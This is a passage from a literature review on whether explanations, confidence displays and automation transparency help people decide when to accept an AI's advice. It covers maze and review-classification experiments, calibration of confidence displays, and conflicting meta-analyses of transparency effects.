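On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone and 89% of the time with the AI's recommendation and confidence figure. When the words behind the AI's verdict were also highlighted, they were right 88% of the time. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, people who saw an explanation did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, so the net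 change was small.

Better explanations did not solve the problem. Phrases that a researcher picked by hand were not significantly more helpful than those the software picked. The researchers also tried a display that gave reasons for both verdicts whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but they still had to find the right answer themselves, and their overall accuracy hardly changed.

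The confidence figures may have been more useful than the explanations. On each set of reviews, the AI was right on 24 of the 25 cases where it was more confident and 18 of the 25 where it was less confident. Someone who accepted the 25 more confident verdicts and judged the other 25 reviews alone, with 82% accuracy, would be right 89% of the time, which is what people achieved on the beer reviews. The match could be a coincidence, because no group saw the recommendation without the confidence figure, and the reviews on which the AI was less confident may also have been harder for people. But the figures did distinguish cases where people should accept the advice from cases where they would do better alone, which is the condition given earlier for useful confidence information.

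### Explanations that made checking cheaper

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that many such studies used explanations that took about as much effort to check as the task itself. They ran five online experiments with a total of 731 people, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI, which was right 80% of the time, suggested an exit and highlighted a path to it as an explanation. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could find the mistake.

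The first experiment used mazes of three sizes. In the large mazes (50 by 50 squares), the highlighted path reduced overreliance, which the researchers define as the share of wrong suggestions that people accept, and people's accuracy also improved. The path did not clearly reduce overreliance in the small (10 by 10) or medium (25 by 25) mazes. In the second experiment, the AI described its path in words ("left, up, right, up..."). People accepted more wrong suggestions with the written directions than with the highlighted path, and about as many as with no explanation.

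An invented example shows why a sensible person might behave this way. Suppose a wrong answer is as bad as 10 units of effort, so accepting a suggestion with a 20% chance of being wrong is as bad as 2 units on average. Solving a small maze alone takes 0.5 units, and a large one takes 4. Checking a highlighted path takes 0.4 units in a small maze and 0.5 in a large one, while checking written directions takes 0.6 in a small maze and 3 in a large one. One time in five, a person who checks finds a mistake and then has to solve the maze alone.

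| Average cost | Accept unchecked | Solve alone | Check highlighted path | Check written directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small maze | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Large maze | 2 | 4 | 1.3 | 3.8 |
| Large maze, errors three times as costly | 6 | 4 | 1.3 | 3.8 |

People do well to solve the small maze themselves, and the highlighted path saves them no effort. In the large maze, accepting the suggestion is the best choice unless the highlighted path makes it easy enough to check. Written directions don't change the choice, because following them takes almost as much effort as solving the maze. The last row shows that higher stakes should make people more careful even without an explanation. In the fourth experiment, 114 people earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each large maze they got right, and they accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was higher.

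This account explains the results better than the idea that people defer to machines out of habit. The medium mazes are a partial exception, because the researchers had predicted the highlighted path would help there too. They say these mazes were not hard enough, which is plausible, but anyone could say the same after any null result unless they had measured the effort beforehand.

In the third experiment, the display coloured the path blue after it crossed a wall. Nobody who saw this display accepted a wrong suggestion. Only 15 people tested it, with three wrong suggestions each, so the true rate of accepting wrong suggestions could still be several per cent. More importantly, the display could mark the mistake only because the software had the locations of the walls. A designer whose software can detect that a path goes through a wall would normally have it find another path. The result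 does show that people don't insist on following an AI once they have seen that it is wrong.

The highlighted paths were also more dependable than most explanations from a real model, because they exposed every error. If a medical model mistakes a shadow for a tumour, highlighting the shadow shows the doctor where to look, but the doctor still needs to know what a tumour looks like.

### Confidence and the user's impression of it

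A learned classifier can calculate a probability for each possible answer, so showing its confidence is easy. But the probabilities may be badly calibrated. *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers) tested what happens when people see them. Each of 135 participants sorted 192 distorted pictures into 16 categories, such as "bear" or "truck", first alone and then after seeing a classifier's advice. About half saw only the classifier's top choice. The others saw all the options it rated likely, with darker green showing higher confidence.

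The experiment used three classifiers, one better than the average person, one about equal and one worse. Showing the classifier's confidence raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% with the best classifier, lowered them by 23% with the worst, and made no significant difference with the middle one. If people were right 80% of the time without the display, they would be right about 82% of the time with it when using the best classifier and about 75.5% when using the worst.

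The display also changed how often people switched to another answer after seeing the advice. The odds of switching fell by 30% with the best classifier and rose by 56% with the worst. Showing confidence therefore made people rely less on the best classifier and more on the worst.

Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suspect that poor calibration, which was most severe in the worst classifier, was the cause. If so, the display was faithful to the probabilities the classifier calculated but misled people about how often the classifier was right. The experiment can't confirm this, since the classifiers differed in accuracy as well as calibration. The confidence display also offered second and third guesses, which gave people more answers to switch to. Each combination of classifier and display had only 20 to 24 participants. The analysis, as described, accounted for how distorted the pictures were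 but not for differences between people, so the results are probably less certain than the p-values suggest.

Users judge a language model's confidence mainly from its prose. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) compared models' internal confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in them. Readers overestimated the models' accuracy when they saw the models' default explanations. Longer explanations made readers more confident even though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers adjusted the wording to match the models' internal confidence, readers estimated accuracy better and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

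The models' default prose thus did not accurately reflect their confidence. It left out uncertainty that was present in their internal probabilities, and changing the wording conveyed some of it. Tejeda Lemus's worst classifier had a different problem. Its probabilities were themselves misleading, and no choice of words or colours can fix that.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) tested other features of a language model's answers in an experiment with 308 people. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, as in Bansal's experiments. People relied less on incorrect answers when the response gave sources or when its explanation was inconsistent. Designers can add sources for this purpose. Inconsistencies can help people notice wrong answers, so people may rely more on incorrect answers if a model's explanations become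 consistent faster than its answers become correct.

### Do explanations help only when they make an answer easier to verify?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let a person verify the AI's answer. It adds that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the method of explanation, so explanations have limited benefit.

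The claim accounts for much of the evidence. A highlighted path through a maze is close to a proof, because the answer is right if the path crosses no wall and reaches the exit. Highlighted words in a review prove little, because the review may begin with praise and end with a complaint. Checking for that requires reading the review, which takes about 17 seconds and is the task itself. The claim also fits RoboLeader, whose stated reason identified the single fact people had to check.

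If Fok and Weld are right, an explanation can be useful without being faithful to how the AI reached its answer. The AI in the maze experiments was simulated, so the highlighted path didn't reflect a real search, but it still helped. Similarly, a language model's argument for an answer can be useful if a reader can check each step, even if the model reached the answer in some other way.

The claim risks being true by definition. If "useful" means that people reject more wrong answers, and "verifiable" means that people can tell when answers are wrong, each implies the other. Researchers can avoid this by measuring the effort of checking separately. For example, they could instruct one group to check every answer and time how long it takes with and without the explanation. If the claim is right, the time saved should predict how much the explanation helps a second group, who can choose whether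 to check.

The adjusted wording in Steyvers's experiments is a good counter-example to Fok and Weld's claim. It helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, although a phrase such as "I'm not sure" doesn't make an answer easier to check. The pilots who saw an icing aid's confidence also benefited, although they couldn't verify its diagnosis. Fok and Weld could reply that a statement of confidence isn't an explanation. Their claim would then hold, but only for explanations, and a designer would be wrong to conclude that nothing helps when verification is hard.

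Information about how a system works is harder to dismiss. An operator who knows that Lyons's robot relies partly on ground sensors can doubt its results after an enemy tampers with those sensors, even if the operator can't check the marked location. For this purpose, the explanation must be faithful. If the display named satellite images as the robot's main source when the sensors had determined the result, the operator would trust a location that the enemy may have chosen.

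Explanations can also help people accept good advice they can't check, as in the camouflage experiments of Dzindolet and colleagues. Those experiments are a weaker counter-example, because the explanation also encouraged people to rely on advice when they shouldn't have.

The book-review results from Bansal and colleagues are weaker evidence still. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw an explanation of its verdict did 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. This is the reverse of the result for beer reviews, although the highlighting worked in the same way. Bansal and colleagues point out that most people could recognise the AI's mistakes about books without help, and may have learned to rely on it less. The AI was wrong about only eight book reviews in the set, so a few unusual ones could have produced the difference.

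Some decisions have no answer to verify. Benk and Sokol distinguish three levels at which an AI might help: choosing among options, choosing a strategy for the decision, and working out the goals and options. In their example, a hiker follows correct advice about which path is shorter and gets caught in a storm. The hiker needed help at the second or third level. A note that the tool compares only distances could have prompted the hiker to think about shelter. If accurate, the note would have been useful without verifying anything.

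An explanation can therefore help in at least two ways, by giving people an easy way to check the answer or by telling them what the system relied on. An experiment could separate the two by testing all four combinations of easy or hard to check and faithful or unfaithful explanations. Participants would first accept or reject a series of recommendations, then predict where the system will fail on new cases. If Fok and Weld are right about single decisions, ease of checking should matter most when participants judge recommendations. Faithfulness should matter most when they predict failures, which is closer to the position of an operator who works with the same system for years.

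## What reviews and meta-analyses conclude

Experiments on transparency have produced conflicting results, and researchers who have tried to combine them have reached different conclusions. Bhaskara, Skinner and Loft (2020) reviewed a handful of experiments individually, and van de Merwe and colleagues later did the same for a larger set. Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023), in *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*, and Rajabiyazdi, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, instead calculated average effects across studies. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, calculated average effects for people working with AI and examined whether explanations or confidence figures made a difference.

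| Synthesis | Studies | Inclusion rule | Outcomes | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bhaskara, Skinner and Loft | 5 | Tests of displays based on transparency models | Performance, awareness, trust, workload | Emerging evidence of more accurate use, but more transparency was not always better |
| van de Merwe and colleagues | 17 | Peer-reviewed experiments from 2000 to January 2021 comparing degrees of transparency in safety-critical work | Awareness, workload, performance | Favourable trend without added workload when people answer proposals or supervise agents |
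| Sargent and colleagues | 81 | Studies that introduced or increased transparency, broadly defined | Accuracy, speed, dependence and awareness, among others | Large gain in accuracy, medium gain in speed, more dependence, better awareness |
| Rajabiyazdi | 10, from 46 eligible | Randomised experiments that disclosed information about the automation | Task performance | No basis for concluding that transparency helps on average |
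| Vaccaro and colleagues | 106 | Experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and both together | Task performance | No significant difference with explanations or confidence figures |

### Counting results one by one

The conclusions of small reviews depend heavily on which experiments they include. Rajabiyazdi and Jamieson's 2020 review of transparency models also covered five experiments, only two of which were in Bhaskara, Skinner and Loft's review. Rajabiyazdi and Jamieson judged the evidence for the models incomplete or inconclusive, while Bhaskara, Skinner and Loft saw emerging evidence that transparency makes people use automation more accurately.

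Van de Merwe and colleagues selected 17 of 1,575 papers and recorded whether each outcome improved, worsened or showed no effect. They would have preferred to combine the figures, but some papers reported few or no statistics. A tally like this gives an experiment with ten participants the same weight as one with 176. It can also make consistent evidence look mixed. If a display helped equally in ten experiments, and each had a 40% chance of detecting the benefit, about four would report an improvement and six no effect.

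The favourable trend for people who supervise automation comes from only three papers. One of them reports the nuclear experiments described earlier, the third of which found no benefit and some harm. Results were unclear for people who only monitored the automation. Only five of the 17 studies measured awareness, workload and performance together, so the finding that performance improves "without added workload" comes largely from combining results from different experiments.

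How researchers measure situation awareness also affects the result. In one of the 17 studies, awareness improved as measured by questions about the situation, but not as measured by participants' ratings of their own awareness. Even a real gain in awareness may not improve decisions much. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between awareness and task performance.

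### Why 81 studies and ten studies can disagree

A meta-analysis usually expresses an effect as the difference between two groups' averages, divided by the standard deviation of people's scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Rajabiyazdi used a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to vary between studies. It gives study i the weight

wᵢ = 1 / (vᵢ + τ²)

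where vᵢ is the variance due to chance in that study and τ² is the variance of the true effects. If the true effects differ widely, even a large study shows only what happened in its own setting, so the model gives it little more weight than a small one.

An invented example shows how much the number of studies matters. Suppose transparency has an average effect of 0.3, the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.5, and each study has a standard error of 0.2. With ten studies, the 95% confidence interval for the average would run from about −0.03 to 0.63, so the analyst could not conclude that transparency helps. With 81 studies, the interval would run from about 0.18 to 0.42, which would support that conclusion.

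With these numbers, though, transparency would do harm in about 27% of settings, no matter how many studies the analyst had. A designer deciding whether a new display will help needs to know this spread as well as the average. Rajabiyazdi also stresses this, and concludes that there is little evidence that transparency is a "generalizable principle". That is reasonable if it means that nobody can count on the benefit in a new system. Ten studies are too few to show that transparency has no benefit on average, or to establish where it helps. When Rajabiyazdi divided them by the skill that participants needed, eight fell into one group and the other two groups had one each.

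The number of studies can't fully explain the disagreement, because Sargent and colleagues found a large gain in accuracy. If the average in the example were 0.8 instead of 0.3, even ten studies would give an interval of 0.47 to 1.13, well above zero. The two meta-analyses must also differ in what they compared.

### Different definitions and baselines

Pharmer and colleagues report that the larger meta-analysis, which their co-author Wickens also worked on, defined transparency broadly. The definition included the raw data behind the advice, the automation's confidence in its own accuracy, and instructions about its algorithm. Raw data can improve decisions just by giving people useful facts about the task, so a broad definition may produce a larger average benefit without showing that understanding the automation helps.

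Van de Merwe and colleagues searched for studies from 2000 onward, but the oldest one that met their criteria was from 2014. Their review therefore leaves out the 2006 icing experiment with pilots and the 2013 experiments with drivers, all of which found benefits from showing the automation's confidence or uncertainty. Saghafian and colleagues also say that definitions of transparency vary across the wider literature and that results are mixed.

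Studies that agree on a definition may still use different baselines. In Rajabiyazdi's simplest comparison, one group sees one more type of information than the other. Adding a second type to a display with one therefore counts the same as adding a ninth to a display with eight, though the ninth may well help less or even hinder the operator.

In Rajabiyazdi's own experiment, 24 chemical engineering students judged whether parts of a hydraulic system needed replacing, with advice from a machine learning model. They saw the model's decision rules, a graph of how much each input had influenced the model, or both. Rajabiyazdi found no evidence that the rationale improved reliance, trust, performance or workload. But all three displays gave some rationale, so comparing them can't show whether a rationale is better than none.

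Research on AI often compares a team of a person and an AI with either one working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment by Cabrera and others in which people identified fake hotel reviews. People with the AI's advice were right 69% of the time, which was better than people alone (55%) but worse than the AI alone (73%).

The averages in the meta-analysis show the same contrast, with teams doing better than people alone (0.64) but worse than the person or the system, whichever did better alone (−0.23). Neither figure measures what a more transparent display adds, which would require comparing it with a less transparent display that gives the same advice.

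### A large gain without catching more mistakes

Most of these syntheses measure accuracy across all the advice, right and wrong. Because most aids are usually right, this measure mainly reflects how people respond to good advice. If an aid is right in a share r of cases, the change in accuracy is

r × (change in the share of right advice accepted) + (1 − r) × (change in the share of wrong advice rejected)

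In a hypothetical example, an aid gives 90 correct and 10 wrong recommendations, and designers compare their existing display with two more transparent ones.

| | Existing display | New display 1 | New display 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right advice accepted, of 90 | 72 | 81 | 81 |
| Wrong advice rejected, of 10 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Right decisions, of 100 | 77 | 86 | 84 |
| Recommendations accepted, of 100 | 77 | 86 | 88 |

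If people's scores have a standard deviation of nine points, the effect size is 1.0 for display 1 and about 0.8 for display 2. A meta-analyst would call both gains large, even though people catch no more errors with display 1 and fewer with display 2. Both displays also make people depend more on the automation. Sargent and colleagues' findings of greater accuracy and greater dependence could therefore occur without any improvement in catching errors, as in the pooled vehicle-management experiments.

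The aid's reliability can reverse the result. If only half of the advice were right and people responded at the same rates, display 2 would lower accuracy by five points. Two experimenters using aids of different reliability could therefore test the same display, observe the same behaviour and reach opposite conclusions about whether it helps.

Van de Merwe and colleagues do discuss the two kinds of decision separately. They write that three studies found improvements both in accepting correct proposals and in rejecting incorrect ones. However, when they describe the individual results, they mention both rates for only one of these studies, and overall accuracy for the other two. One of those two appears to be the 2021 uncrewed-vehicle experiment by Bhaskara, Loft and others, in which, as mentioned earlier, more transparency led people to reject wrong advice less often. (The two accounts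 may refer to different levels of transparency.)

Reviewers can't easily fix this by instead counting the experiments that showed a significant change in the rejection rates. Each person received so few wrong recommendations that most experiments would show no significant effect even if there were a modest benefit.

### Explanations, confidence and feedback in AI studies

Vaccaro and colleagues compared 142 results from teams in which people saw an explanation of the AI's output with 228 from teams in which they did not. They made the same comparison for confidence figures. Negative numbers in the middle column mean the team did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

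| | Compared with the better of person and AI | Compared with the person alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With explanations | −0.25 | 0.62 |
| Without explanations | −0.21 | 0.65 |
| With confidence figures | −0.12 | 0.59 |
| Without confidence figures | −0.29 | 0.66 |

None of these differences was significant. The supplementary table's p-values for these groups don't match its confidence intervals, so the p-values are best ignored. Teams with confidence figures did better by the first measure and slightly worse by the second, which suggests that the experiments also differed in other ways. For example, researchers may have added explanations or confidence figures to particular kinds of task.

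Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should focus less on explanations and confidence and more on the type of task and the relative ability of the person and the AI. When people were better than the AI, the team outperformed either alone (0.46), perhaps because these people also knew when to overrule the AI. When the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone (−0.54). AI systems have improved greatly since the last of these experiments appeared in 2023, so the AI is probably now the better of the two more often.

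In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) object that most of these experiments gave people no chance to learn when to trust the AI. The typical experiment had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether participants had been right. Only ten of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback.

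In their reanalysis, teams that had explanations but no feedback did worse than the better team member working alone (−0.31). Teams with both explanations and feedback tended to do better (0.30), but the 95% credible interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. Explanations might become useful once people have seen which kinds tend to accompany mistakes.

There is still little evidence for this. Only 24 results came from teams with both explanations and feedback, and no experiment gave feedback to some people and withheld it from others. When Berger and colleagues controlled for each of the other study characteristics in turn, the direction of the effect did not change, which makes it less likely that any one of them explains the difference. But the students in the vehicle-management task learned after every mission whether the aid had been right, and seeing its reasons still did not make them reject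 significantly more wrong advice. Feedback may mainly teach people how much to trust an AI overall. In three studies for which Berger and colleagues had data on individual decisions, participants learned to follow a better AI when they had informative signals.

### Participants and missing results

Students and other non-experts took part in 12 of the 17 studies that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed. Of the four studies that used people with relevant experience, two tested ordinary drivers, one tested nuclear operators and one tested airline pilots. In the AI meta-analysis, expertise made no significant difference, and the average loss was −0.23 for both experts and non-experts. This is only mildly reassuring, because most of those participants chose between a few options and did not have to run a plant or fly an aircraft at the same time.

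Researchers may also be less likely to publish experiments where transparency made no difference, which would make the average benefit look too large. Van de Merwe and colleagues excluded technical reports, where some of these results may have appeared. They also found a study that measured workload in two ways but reported neither result. Rajabiyazdi had not yet assessed the risk of publication bias when presenting the meta-analysis in 2023.

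Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI teams did worse on average than the better of the human or the AI alone. They argue that publication bias is unlikely to explain this result, since journals would presumably favour experiments in which teams did well. This argument doesn't apply to the finding that AI helps people, and their check for missing studies was less reassuring for that finding. The argument also doesn't rule out bias in the comparison of teams with and without explanations.

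Berger and colleagues call on researchers to share data on each decision participants make, so that others can study how people learn. If these data also recorded when the advice was wrong, reviewers could calculate how often people caught the mistakes, even in experiments that published only overall accuracy.
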